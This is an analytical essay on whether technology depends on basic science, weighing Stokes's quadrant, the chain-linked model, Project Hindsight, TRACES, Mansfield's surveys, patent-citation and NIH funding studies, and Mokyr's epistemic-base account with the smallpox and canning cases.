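To replace the first line, Stokes asks two separate questions about a piece of research. Does it seek fundamental understanding? Do the researchers have a use in mind? The answers give four boxes:

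| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek understanding** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr was trying to work out the structure of the atom and had no immediate use for the answer. Edison wanted to sell electric lighting and did not let his team stop to ask what their discoveries meant. When he noticed an odd electrical effect from a hot filament in a vacuum, he wrote it down and moved on. Rosenberg suggested to Stokes that if Edison had pursued the effect, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

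Pasteur doesn't fit on the line. He wanted a fundamental understanding of disease and fermentation, and he also wanted to stop wine from spoiling and sheep from dying of anthrax. Putting him in the middle would suggest that he was only half interested in each. He belongs at both ends, which is impossible on a single line. Stokes therefore bends the line at its midpoint into a right angle, so that understanding and use each have their own axis and Pasteur can score highly on both.

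Stokes's boxes classify research, not people. Pasteur first studied crystals out of pure curiosity, and Stokes says only the mature Pasteur did nothing but applied work. Stokes says the remaining box is not empty but does not discuss what belongs there.

Stokes mainly argues against the view, shared by the Bowman committee, that practical aims spoil basic research. Pasteur is strong evidence that the two can go together. Stokes adds Lord Kelvin, whose physics drew on the needs of industry and empire, and John Maynard Keynes, who wanted to understand economies to end mass unemployment. These examples do not show how often research with a practical aim turns out to be fundamental, because Stokes chose people who succeeded and leaves out those who started with a practical problem and never reached fundamental results.

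The four boxes also don't refute the sequence claim, because they describe what researchers want, not what happens first. Someone could accept all four and still think that every new product starts in Bohr's box or Pasteur's. Stokes relies on cases like Langmuir's to replace the second line. He describes scientific understanding and technological skill as two "loosely coupled trajectories". Each often advances without the other, but sometimes either one strongly affects the other, and research like Pasteur's often links them.

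### Whether the alternatives rule anything out

The linear model is at least easy to refute, as the shipping container showed. It is much harder to think of an innovation that would refute the chain-linked model, which has a direct link for innovations that began with research, a central chain for those that began with customers, and another path for products that led to new science. Kline and Rosenberg are a little inconsistent about the number of paths. They say there are five, but their conclusion lists six because it separately counts the research that firms keep up as a backup. Stokes's boxes are even harder to refute, since any research is either aimed at a use or not, and either aimed at understanding or not. "Loosely coupled" trajectories are also compatible with almost any history.

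The chain-linked model filled every row of the transistor table partly because a model with enough arrows can describe anything after the fact without explaining it. Making the diagram more precise would not solve this problem. In *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues (2014) propose redrawing the diagram with standard building blocks and the diagram languages that engineers use, but they leave the model's account of how innovation proceeds unchanged.

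The best reply is that the diagram is only part of what Kline and Rosenberg claim. They also say that most innovations start with a design, that most rely on knowledge people in the firm already have, and that new discoveries rarely start an innovation. Evidence could disprove these claims. If historians traced a hundred innovations and found that sixty had started with a recent discovery, Kline and Rosenberg would be wrong, even though all sixty would fit their diagram.

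Kline and Rosenberg's account of predictive science can also be tested. If they are right, firms should need fewer prototypes and spend less on development where scientists can calculate the results in advance. A study could compare electric motors with jet engines, or the same industry before and after its science improved. Stokes's substantive claim, that much fundamental science comes from people with practical aims, would be in doubt if most such people turned out to have made only small technical improvements.

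A model can also be useful without ruling much out. Managers can use the chain-linked diagram as a checklist to remember to plan for failed tests, which was Pirtle's concern, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on basic research. To decide that, a government needs to know how often innovations draw on new science, and how old the science is when they do. Kline and Rosenberg offer well-chosen cases, but the tabulation they cite is about whether innovations began with a market need, not whether they used new science.

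## What studies found about technology's debt to science

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much new technology owes to basic research and reached opposite results. The Department of Defense traced the origins of the technology in twenty weapon systems and found almost nothing that came from undirected science. The National Science Foundation paid for a similar study of five civilian innovations, which found that about 70 percent of the key events behind them were research with no practical mission. Later researchers surveyed firms, counted the scientific papers that patents cite, and looked for chance differences in funding that could serve as natural experiments.

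### Project Hindsight

The American armed services spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and officials wanted to know whether it had been worthwhile. Some critics thought that NASA and the National Science Foundation could supply most of the science the military needed. Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed the study that followed. Its final report is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969).

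Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers each took a weapon or piece of equipment, such as a missile or a transport aircraft, and looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked its engineers where each idea had come from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached whoever had thought of it. They called a new idea and the work that tested it an "event". Each team had about three months. Together they documented 710 events, which Isenson thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

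The teams classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. In nearly all the scientific events, the researchers were working on a problem that somebody needed to solve. Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the official who had proposed the project, summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1967 and attributed 0.3 percent of the events, or about two, to undirected science.

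Hindsight's dates are strong evidence against the sequence claim. Development had already started when 41 percent of the events for the Lance missile and 60 percent of those for Minuteman II happened. The developers of Lance and at least two other systems had gone ahead after assurances that the necessary knowledge was available, but Isenson concluded from the dates that these assurances were wrong. The National Science Foundation had advised in 1952 that development should wait for an adequate foundation of research, but these engineers found out what they needed to know by starting development. The order also depended on how managers ran a project. The developers of two naval mines spent longer on prototypes before full development, and the events for those mines were spread much more evenly over time.

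Hindsight partly supports the dependence claim, since the weapons owed a great deal to old science but much less to new science. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. But Isenson wrote that counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in these weapons would give a total far larger than the number of recent events. He also doubted that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

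Undirected research also helped in ways that the count of events leaves out. It trained many of the people who did the work, and about 92 percent of the contributors whose education the teams knew had degrees in science or engineering. It produced precise instruments that engineers later adopted.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that the Department of Defense had directly funded 85 percent of the events, although it paid for only an estimated 55 to 65 percent of the country's research. The office concluded that the department could not rely on others for the knowledge it needed. This result suited a department defending its research budget. The investigators were mostly the department's own staff, who presumably found it easier to trace work in laboratories they knew.

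### TRACES

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), the National Science Foundation's 1968 study, examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a method of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) compares TRACES with Hindsight. The TRACES researchers followed events back as far as the 1850s and sorted them into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development. Non-mission research made up about 70 percent of the events and was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation. The TRACES history of ferrites starts with non-mission research in crystal chemistry.

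### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is how far back the researchers looked. Hindsight's teams generally traced technology back only to 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Work on the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so the 1945 limit covered only the nine years before it.

The TRACES results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70 percent of the non-mission events had already happened twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. Ten years before, the figures were 85 and 62 percent. Suppose that TRACES had 100 events, of which 70 were non-mission, and that the other 30 all followed the timing of mission-oriented research. A shorter search would then have found the following:

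| Years searched before the innovation | Non-mission events | Other events | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 20 | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |

Development probably came later than other work, which would make the true shares lower. But even if all 30 of the other events fell in the last ten years, non-mission research would still make up 26 percent of the events in that period, compared with the 0.3 percent that Hindsight found. The shorter search therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

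The choice of cases probably explains more of the difference. Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier one that did roughly the same job, so it left out any science that both had used. Isenson admitted that a study of the first atomic bomb would have given a very different result, with a few events involving physicists like Einstein and Fermi accounting for most of it. TRACES looked at innovations that were new in kind. Two of its five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, were also tools for scientists, so their inventors were likely to draw on recent science.

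TRACES and Hindsight also defined their categories differently. TRACES sorted research by its purpose, while Hindsight first separated science from technology by the kind of work. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that TRACES could count the development of a new material as non-mission research, but Hindsight counted it as technology. A new magnetic ceramic that a university chemist made out of curiosity might therefore count as basic research in TRACES and as technology in Hindsight. Hindsight also defined undirected research narrowly, excluding anything that clearly belonged to a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, even if the scientists were simply curious.

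Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were large and leaky. But parts can all be necessary to a computer without being equally important to its history. By his own account, engineers worked on smaller capacitors because large ones would have cancelled out the benefit of the transistor's small size. One scientific advance had prompted several technological ones, and counting them separately made science look less important.

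Neither study is a good guide to technology in general, because neither used a random sample of innovations. Hindsight mostly measured what recent research added to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES measured how much science lay behind a few striking innovations. Both results could be right. They fit the reservoir model fairly well, since engineers seem to draw mainly on knowledge that is decades old.

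The Hindsight results were controversial as soon as the department shared a preview in 1966, and the dispute may have affected the later report, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. The report's preface says that the project had not comprehensively studied the influence of science on technology. That is a fair description, so critics of basic research should not rely much on the 0.3 percent figure.

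### Asking firms what they needed

The economist Edwin Mansfield took a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries and asked their research executives about products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985. How many could the firm not have developed without a delay of at least a year, if there had been no academic research in the previous fifteen years? Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, reports these answers:

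| Industry | Firms | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 2% |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 2% |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Average of industries | | 11% | 9% |

Another 8 percent of products and 6 percent of processes had very substantial help from recent academic research, though the firms could have developed them without it. The average time from the academic finding to the market was about seven years. Mansfield (1998) found somewhat higher shares in similar data from 77 firms for 1986 to 1994.

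These figures support a modest version of the dependence claim. About nine-tenths of the products did not need recent academic research, but Mansfield deliberately left out older science, so the table doesn't show how many of them needed thermodynamics or quantum theory. He also asked about academic research, which is not always basic research. A university engineer who tests alloys for a manufacturer, for example, is doing academic research with a practical aim.

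The answers depend on the executives' guesses about what would have happened without recent academic research. They thought the affected innovations would have taken at least nine more years on average, which is hard for anyone to know. Some of the industry samples are also tiny. Mansfield found that firms that spent more of their sales revenue on research relied more on academic work, and that once he allowed for this, the differences between industries were not statistically significant.

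Mansfield went on to estimate the return to society from academic research. He assumed that research done this year leads to new products seven years later, and that without it the same products would arrive eight years later still. The research therefore brings benefits from year 7 to year 14. If the research costs *C* and the benefits are *X* a year, the rate of return is the interest rate *i* that makes the two sides equal:

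*C* = *X*/(1 + *i*)⁷ + *X*/(1 + *i*)⁸ + … + *X*/(1 + *i*)¹⁴

He estimated a rate of 28 percent. At that rate, each dollar of research would have to produce about $1.43 of benefits in each of the eight years.

Most of this benefit went to customers rather than the innovating firms. Without customers' gains from new products, the return falls to 10 percent, which implies benefits of only about 33 cents a year. Mansfield did not measure these gains for every product. Based on earlier studies of other innovations, he assumed they were eight times the firms' gross profits. He then checked ten products that had relied on academic research, and the ratio was above eight for all of them. This supports his assumption, but ten products is a small sample for checking a number that determines three-quarters of the result.

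Mansfield called the estimate very tentative and made several assumptions that lower it. It compares all the world's academic research with none, so it can't show the return on an extra dollar of research spending. It also doesn't depend on the claim that innovation starts with science. Mansfield wrote that innovation often doesn't follow the linear model in practice, and that his calculation would be just as valid if academics had been responding to industry's problems.

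### How firms use public research

The Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994 tested the sequence claim more directly. Under the linear model, universities should mostly give firms ideas for new projects. If engineers turn to research when they get stuck, as Kline and Rosenberg said, universities should also help firms finish projects already under way. The economist Wesley Cohen, with Nelson and Walsh, used the survey to compare the two kinds of help in *Links and Impacts* (2002). They found that research in universities and government laboratories suggested new projects and helped complete existing ones about equally often.

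*Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh 2001) gives more detail on the survey, which drew 1,267 responses from research managers across American manufacturing. Customers were the most common source of new projects, followed by the firm's own manufacturing operations, joint ventures and universities. For finishing projects, manufacturing operations came first and customers second, and universities were again fourth.

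Manufacturers used findings from universities in about 29 percent of their research and development, instruments and techniques in 22 percent, and prototypes in only 8 percent. So universities seldom gave firms something to develop into a product, and more often supplied knowledge or tools for the firms' own projects.

Managers said they learned about university research mainly from publications, followed by informal conversations, conferences and consulting. Patents and licences mattered much less, except in the drug industry. This supports the earlier objection to judging universities by their licence income.

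Industries outside high technology also relied on universities. Drug firms were the most likely to get new projects from university research, followed by firms in petroleum, steel and machine tools. Makers of cars and trucks were the most likely to get help from it in finishing projects. Petroleum's high rank is surprising, because Mansfield's oil firms credited recent academic research with only 1 percent of their products. Mansfield had only three oil firms, so chance may explain some of the difference. The questions also differed. Mansfield would not have counted a project that a university paper suggested to an oil company if the company would have thought of it anyway a few months later.

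Walsh acknowledged that the survey covered only recent research, not older knowledge. An engineer who uses mechanics every day may not think of it as university research. The survey also doesn't measure how important each use was, because it counts a paper as useful whether it saved a whole project or an afternoon's work.

### Patents that cite papers

Patents provide much more evidence, because they cite earlier patents and scientific papers that bear on the invention. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these citations to measure the distance between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers, but cites a patent that does, is two steps away, and so on.

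"The Dual Frontier," a 2017 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, found that 61 percent of patents connect to a scientific paper by some chain of citations. Of the papers that other papers had cited at least once, 80 percent connect to a later patent. The typical distance was two to four citations. Papers in computer science and nanotechnology were close to patents, while those in mathematics were much further away. Patents that cited papers directly tended to have more influence on later patents.

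A chain of citations can connect things that have little to do with each other, so this is weaker evidence for the dependence claim than it looks. For example, a patent for a mechanical bicycle lock might cite an earlier lock with an electronic alarm, whose patent cites a paper on semiconductors. The mechanical lock would be two citations away from solid-state physics but use none of it. This becomes more likely as the chain gets longer.

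Even a direct citation does not prove that the inventor used the paper. Patents cite papers partly to show what was already known, so that the patent office can judge what is new, and a lawyer may add a paper that the inventor has never read. Citations also miss much of the science that inventors do use. Someone who designs a turbine relies on Carnot's principle without citing him, and a firm that hires a physicist may learn far more from the physicist than from any paper it cites. The 39 percent of patents with no citation link to a paper may therefore still depend on science.

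Citations from patents to academic papers rose rapidly in the 1990s, which might mean that industry had come to depend more on science. Branstetter and Ogura (2005), in *Is Academic Science Driving a Surge in Industrial Innovation?*, concluded that inventors were using more academic knowledge, but that the growth was concentrated in inventions related to biology. The drug industry also stands out in Mansfield's results and in the Carnegie Mellon survey, so evidence from medicine is a poor guide to technology as a whole.

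*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), by Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, traced the results of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30 percent produced papers that later patents cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in their chance of being cited this way. This finding counts against both the view that basic research is useless to industry and the view that it is the best way to get new technology.

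In 2025 Azoulay, Sampat and two colleagues asked what would have happened if the NIH's budget had been 40 percent smaller. They identified the grants that would probably not have been funded, because reviewers had ranked them lowest among those that were. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved in the United States since 2000 had patents that cited research from such grants. Some of these drugs might have been developed anyway, since some of the citations will have been incidental and other scientists might have made some of the same discoveries later.

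### What happens when funding changes

Citations can't separate the effect of research from the effect of a field's promise. If scientists learn how to treat a disease, the government may spend more on studying it and firms may take out more patents, even if neither affects the other. To measure the effect of funding, economists need cases in which some fields got more money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

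Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat found such cases in the rules of the NIH. Panels of scientists rank grant applications within a scientific area. Separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, then fund the best-ranked applications until their money runs out. Applications just above and below the cut-off are similar in quality, but in some years a combination of disease and scientific area happens to have more applications just above it, and so receives extra money.

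*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) estimates that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 additional patents by private firms. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. This supports Nelson's point that research often proves useful in unexpected places.

The estimate is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys, but it covers only medicine, where patents are unusually important, and a patent is not yet a treatment. It also does not test the whole claim about funding, because the NIH lets scientists propose their own projects, but Congress funds it to fight disease, and its institutes are mostly organised around particular diseases and organs. The scientists have some of the freedom Bush wanted, but much of their research could equally well be called "use-inspired", in Stokes's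 term.

In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and three colleagues estimated how public science affects research at established firms, using changes in federal research budgets that came from changes in the political make-up of congressional committees. New scientific knowledge by itself had little or no effect. Firms did more research when universities trained more scientists with doctorates in relevant fields, and less when universities produced more inventions of their own, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with the established firms.

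This finding can be reconciled with the Carnegie Mellon survey, in which managers called publications their most important source of university research. A firm can use a paper without doing more research as a result, and may even do less because the paper has answered its question. Firms also need scientists who can understand the papers. The result about training agrees with Hindsight, which found that undirected research had helped the military mainly through the people it educated.

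The largest estimates of the return come from studies of the whole economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens examined decisions by Congress since the Second World War to raise or cut research budgets for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimated that non-defence research brought returns of 150 to 300 percent and that government-funded research accounted for about a quarter of the growth in business productivity. The numbers are uncertain because productivity rose only many years after the spending, when much else had changed too. The spending also included a great deal of development, such as building spacecraft, so the estimates are not specific to basic research.

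*Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025) surveys the wider literature and concludes that universities have causal effects on innovation and growth through creating knowledge, training students, and transferring technology, which includes starting companies.

The evidence that public research is worth funding is now fairly strong. But none of these studies gave equal funding to scientists who chose their own topics and to scientists whose funders chose for them, and then compared the resulting technology. The part of the funding claim that Bush and Kilgore fought over therefore remains largely untested.

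| Study | Claim it bears on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Sequence | Against: many events came after development had begun |
| Project Hindsight | Dependence | Weapons owed much to old science, little to recent undirected science |
| TRACES | Dependence | For, in five chosen innovations |
| Mansfield | Dependence | About a tenth of new products needed recent academic research |
| Cohen and colleagues | Sequence | Against: public research helped finish projects as often as it suggested them |
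| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Dependence | Most patents connect to papers, usually indirectly |
| Li, Azoulay and Sampat | Funding | Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to produce papers that patents cite |
| Azoulay and colleagues (2019) | Funding | More public money for medical research led to more private patents |
| Arora and colleagues | Funding | Firms responded to trained scientists, but hardly to new knowledge alone |
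| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Funding | High returns to non-defence research, both basic and applied |

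## The defence of a weaker linear model

Most defenders of the linear model agree with its critics that inventors often make things work before science can explain them, as the builders of steam engines did, and that new products usually draw more on old science than on recent discoveries. They still think that technology could not have gone far without science, but they disagree about how much of the old model this justifies keeping.

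### A refined version

Margherita Balconi, Stefano Brusoni and Luigi Orsenigo wrote *In defence of the linear model* in response to the habit of dismissing the model as simplistic, mechanical or plainly wrong. They argue that many people who refer to the model have a caricature in mind, and that many of the criticisms do not seriously weaken it because a refined version can accept them.

*Technology and basic science* (2014) quotes Jan Fagerberg's summary of the view that Kline and Rosenberg attacked. Fagerberg says that because research comes first in the model, "it is easy to think of this as the critical element". But even if research does come first, a later stage may be the one that most needs money.

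A refined linear model seems compatible with several of the standard objections. A defender can add feedback from tests and customers and still hold that research usually comes first. A defender can also agree that development costs far more than research, because the order of the stages doesn't imply anything about their cost. Even a fifty-year gap between a discovery and the product that uses it fits the model, because the discovery still came first. The shipping container is harder to fit, since it needed no new science.

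One way to deal with the container is to limit the model to industries that depend heavily on science. A reply to the writer Jeffrey Funk in Issues in Science and Technology accepts that some industries draw on scientific advances, while others grow out of what the economist W. Brian Arthur calls "fresh combinations of what already exists". But the limit is useful only if one can identify the science-based industries in advance, rather than applying the label to whichever industries fit the model.

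Mansfield's survey offers an independent way to choose them, since drug firms reported relying on recent academic research far more than oil firms did. Yet even in drugs, the science does not always come first. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and according to Works in Progress, nobody explained how it works until 1971. Chemists did need organic chemistry to make it, so aspirin fits the model if the relevant science is the chemistry of making the drug, but not if it is the biology of how it works in the body.

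Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo also argue that the linear model implies no particular policy unless other assumptions are added. The model's history supports them, since Holland used a sequence of stages to persuade firms to pay for research, and the National Science Foundation used a similar one to justify public money. To get from the order of the stages to Bush's advice, one has to assume that firms will pay for too little research, that a country can't live off foreign science, and that scientists choose topics better than officials do. Any of these could be false even if research always came first. This is a good defence of the model as a description, but it means giving up the claim about funding, which is what most people wanted the model for.

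### Mokyr's epistemic base

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, has a more detailed account of how science contributes to technology. He won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it.

Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. *Propositional knowledge* describes nature and includes discoveries, such as that of Neptune. *Prescriptive knowledge* consists of instructions for doing something and includes inventions, such as the diesel engine. Every technique uses some regularity in nature, and its epistemic base is whatever people know about that regularity. The smallest possible base is the knowledge that the technique works, and Mokyr calls a technique with only that base a "singleton".

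People can find some techniques by accident or by trial and error, with almost no knowledge of why they work. Other techniques require much more knowledge before anyone can invent them. Mokyr finds it hard to imagine people stumbling on magnetic resonance imaging without any idea why it worked. But knowing enough does not guarantee an invention. In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, Mokyr (2002) writes that propositional knowledge "cannot rule in any techniques, but it can rule out a lot".

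The width of a technique's knowledge base matters most after the invention. Someone who knows why a technique works can guess which changes will improve it and which won't. Newton spent years on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew enough not to look for a way to turn lead into gold. When the base is narrow, each improvement takes more effort, and the technique adapts poorly to new uses and soon stops improving. Its users also struggle to diagnose failures. Cloth manufacturers in 1790 wanted to know why colours faded and why some fabrics took dye better than others, and the best chemists of the time could not help them much.

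Mokyr's claim is weaker than it may sound, because the people who use a technique don't need to understand it. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without knowing any biochemistry, although someone designing a painkiller with fewer side effects may need it. The knowledge behind a technique doesn't even have to be true. People once drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and this worked because mosquitoes breed in swamps.

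Mokyr's account is also not the linear model, and he says so. He thinks few important inventions, before or after 1800, came directly from great scientific discoveries, and that science became decisive only after 1870, and even then only in some industries. Much of the knowledge behind eighteenth-century inventions was informal and came from craftsmen. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) said that science drives technology but that technology also feeds back into science, a point he credited to Rosenberg. From Poverty to Progress' *Did Useful Knowledge Cause Modern Prosperity?* leaves out this feedback, summarising his argument with a row of arrows that all point one way, from propositional knowledge to economic growth.

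### Smallpox

Smallpox vaccination began with a very narrow base of knowledge. The earlier method was inoculation, deliberately infecting someone with matter from a smallpox sore in the hope of a mild case. In England this became a competitive business, and inoculators sometimes treated whole villages at once. According to *War Against Smallpox*, a history of vaccination, this revealed people who resisted smallpox because they had already had cowpox. So the crucial fact about nature, that cowpox protects against smallpox, came from practising an older technique that nobody could explain either.

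A farmer called Benjamin Jesty acted on this fact before any doctor did by giving his family cowpox taken from a cow's udder. Undark's *From Cows to Covid* (2021) reports that a surgeon inoculated the boys in the family with smallpox fifteen years later, and they showed none of the usual symptoms. Edward Jenner, a physician, began his own tests in 1796. He took matter from a sore on a young woman's hand and gave it to several people, including a boy of eight, and all of them proved to be protected. Jenner, whose mentor had advised him "Don't think, but try," did not know exactly how or why cowpox gave protection.

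This was enough for vaccination to spread around the world in the decade after 1800, helped by the earlier spread of inoculation, so a narrow base does not always stop a technique from spreading. Later in the century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands, but he had less success. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper, suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he had been able to prove that bacteria were responsible for the deaths.

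Mokyr's explanation for the difference is that people will adopt a technique without a theory if they can easily see that it works, but when the effect is harder to verify, they rely more on whether the theory convinces them. A doctor could test Jenner's method by exposing a vaccinated patient to smallpox and seeing that nothing happened, whereas Semmelweis could only show death rates.

Jenner's idea was harder to apply to diseases without a mild relative like cowpox. A doctor in 1820 who wanted a vaccine against measles had nothing else to try, because he did not know what smallpox and cowpox had in common or what in the matter from the cowpox sore protected people.

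Vaccination could also fail for reasons doctors did not understand. Jenner believed it protected people for life, but the protection fades. When vaccinated patients caught smallpox, their doctors could not tell whether the vaccine had been bad from the start or had worn off. They eventually learned from the pattern of cases to vaccinate people again. This counts a little against Mokyr, since careful records solved the problem without anyone understanding immunity.

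Pasteur found a more general method around 1880. He could grow the microbe that caused a disease and weaken it in the laboratory, so he no longer needed to find a naturally mild relative. His first success came from a botched experiment with chicken cholera, and a rabies vaccine followed in 1885. Luck played a part in his work, as it had in Jenner's, but it gave him a method he could try on other diseases, while Jenner's discovery had worked for only one. Like Jenner, Pasteur did not understand immunity. He only needed to know that particular microbes cause particular diseases and that he could grow them.

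The long wait for a second vaccine is only one case, though, and Jenner may have been exceptionally early. If he was, the wait is weaker evidence of how badly later doctors needed a theory.

### Canned peas

Canning is better evidence on this point because the same technique improved once people understood it. In 1795 the Frenchman Nicolas Appert put food in champagne bottles, corked them loosely, stood them in boiling water and then hammered the corks tight. The food kept for a long time. English makers soon improved the process by switching from glass to tin-plated cans, though they didn't know why it worked.

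Scientists argued about why food spoils until Pasteur showed in the early 1860s that microorganisms were responsible. The MIT scientists Samuel Prescott and William Underwood later worked out the best temperatures for preserving different foods without ruining their flavour and texture. Mokyr also describes a proposal by H. L. Russell of the University of Wisconsin to heat canned peas to 242°F instead of 232°F. The share of cans that spoiled fell from 5 percent to 0.07 percent.

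A canner could have discovered this by trial and error, but none did. One likely reason is that hotter processing can damage the food, so a canner who blamed bad peas or leaking cans would not want to risk it. Someone who knew that a few heat-resistant microbes were surviving had a good reason to try a slightly higher temperature first.

### Science as the foundation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues that science is the foundation of invention but not necessarily its first step. Crawford's Works in Progress essay proposes a "gap" model, in which scientists give inventors concepts and equations, and inventors then go beyond what scientists have explained. Sometimes inventors fill the gap with their own experiments, and sometimes they leave it unfilled and make something that works for unknown reasons. They can do this only if the gap is small enough.

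In some inventions, science narrowed the search without providing the answer. Edison, for example, tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb, but he was looking for one with high resistance because he knew from the physics of circuits that it would need less power. Leo Baekeland also experimented carefully to make Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, but he started from what earlier chemists had learned about phenol and formaldehyde.

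Crawford also thinks that tinkering without science eventually reaches a plateau, and gives sanitation as the example. Reformers who judged water by its look, smell and taste made only limited progress against disease, and cities began to add chlorine only after the germ theory. Crawford's account understates what the reformers achieved. London built its great sewers in the 1860s largely because people blamed bad smells for disease, and the sewers helped to end cholera there. A false theory led to the right remedy, as with malaria. The germ theory's great advantage was that it let engineers test water that looked and smelled clean.

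A more general difficulty with the gap model is that nobody can measure the gap beforehand. We can only infer from Goodyear's success with rubber that his gap was narrow enough, and from the alchemists' failure that theirs was too wide. Mokyr's minimum base has the same problem. Unless someone can estimate it before an invention succeeds or fails, it explains every outcome equally well.

### What would refute the dependence claim

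The dependence claim is easiest to defend in two parts. Some techniques can't arise until people know a good deal about the natural processes involved. Others can arise without such knowledge, but people will not keep improving them for generations unless they learn more about why the techniques work. Under the claim, this knowledge can come after the invention, and it can come from an engineer or a brewer as well as a university physicist.

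The second part would be hard to defend if many poorly understood techniques had kept improving as fast as well understood ones, or if learning why a technique works usually made no difference to how fast it improved afterwards. Livestock breeding looks like a counterexample, because farmers improved sheep and cattle for generations without knowing about genes. But Mokyr counts the observation that offspring tend to resemble their parents as propositional knowledge, which is reasonable, since breeders did rely on it. If such a simple observation can support generations of improvement, though, it is hard to say which techniques should have stalled.

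A fair test would measure each technique's base before looking at how much the technique improved. Historians could choose a set of techniques from 1850 and use letters and manuals to check how well their users could predict the effect of a change they hadn't tried. Shipbuilders might have predicted better than tanners. If the techniques whose users predicted badly improved as much over the next fifty years as the others, Mokyr would be wrong. His own evidence consists mostly of individual histories, like those of canning and steam, which don't show how typical they are.

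The broad pattern of economic growth also supports his view. According to the Nobel background paper, incomes in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early fourteenth century and the early eighteenth, despite windmills and the printing press. Over the past two hundred years they have grown by about 1.5 percent a year, which multiplies income almost twentyfold. Mokyr's explanation is that earlier inventors knew that their techniques worked but not why, so each burst of invention came to an end.

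However, the timing makes it harder to credit science for Britain's growth, which by Mokyr's account had already accelerated after 1830, some forty years before he thinks science became decisive. He can reply that propositional knowledge includes what engineers and craftsmen learned by measuring and comparing machines. This is plausible, but then the early growth supports a claim about knowledge in general and is much weaker evidence about basic research. Other things also changed, and Mokyr himself credits Britain's skilled workers and a Parliament that made it harder for established interests to block new technology.

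### Whether the weaker claim can guide funding

Critics can reply that the dependence claim, in this form, is too weak to be useful. Rosenberg accepted that technology needs science in the long run but still thought the linear model was dead. A minister who knows that techniques eventually stall without understanding still doesn't know whether to spend the next million on physicists, engineers or neither. Even a friendly reviewer of Mokyr's *The Gifts of Athena*, writing for the Independent Institute, calls the bare claim that growth came from useful knowledge "trite", while admiring how Mokyr develops it.

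Mokyr's version gives some guidance on where more knowledge would help. He expects a wider base of knowledge to bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. Suppose a cannery packs 10 million cans of peas a year, of which 500,000 spoil at the old temperature and 7,000 at Russell's. Finding out what was surviving in the cans saved 493,000 cans a year, and further research on spoilage could save at most another 7,000. A government could therefore fund research on techniques that many people use but nobody can explain.

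He also stresses how hard it can be to find out what others already know. In his account, the encyclopedias and scientific societies of the eighteenth century mattered because they made this easier, even when they added no new knowledge. That is a reason to fund teaching and publishing as well as research.

This is more specific than "science matters", but it differs from Bush's advice because it favours use-inspired basic research and gives scientists no special right to choose what to study.

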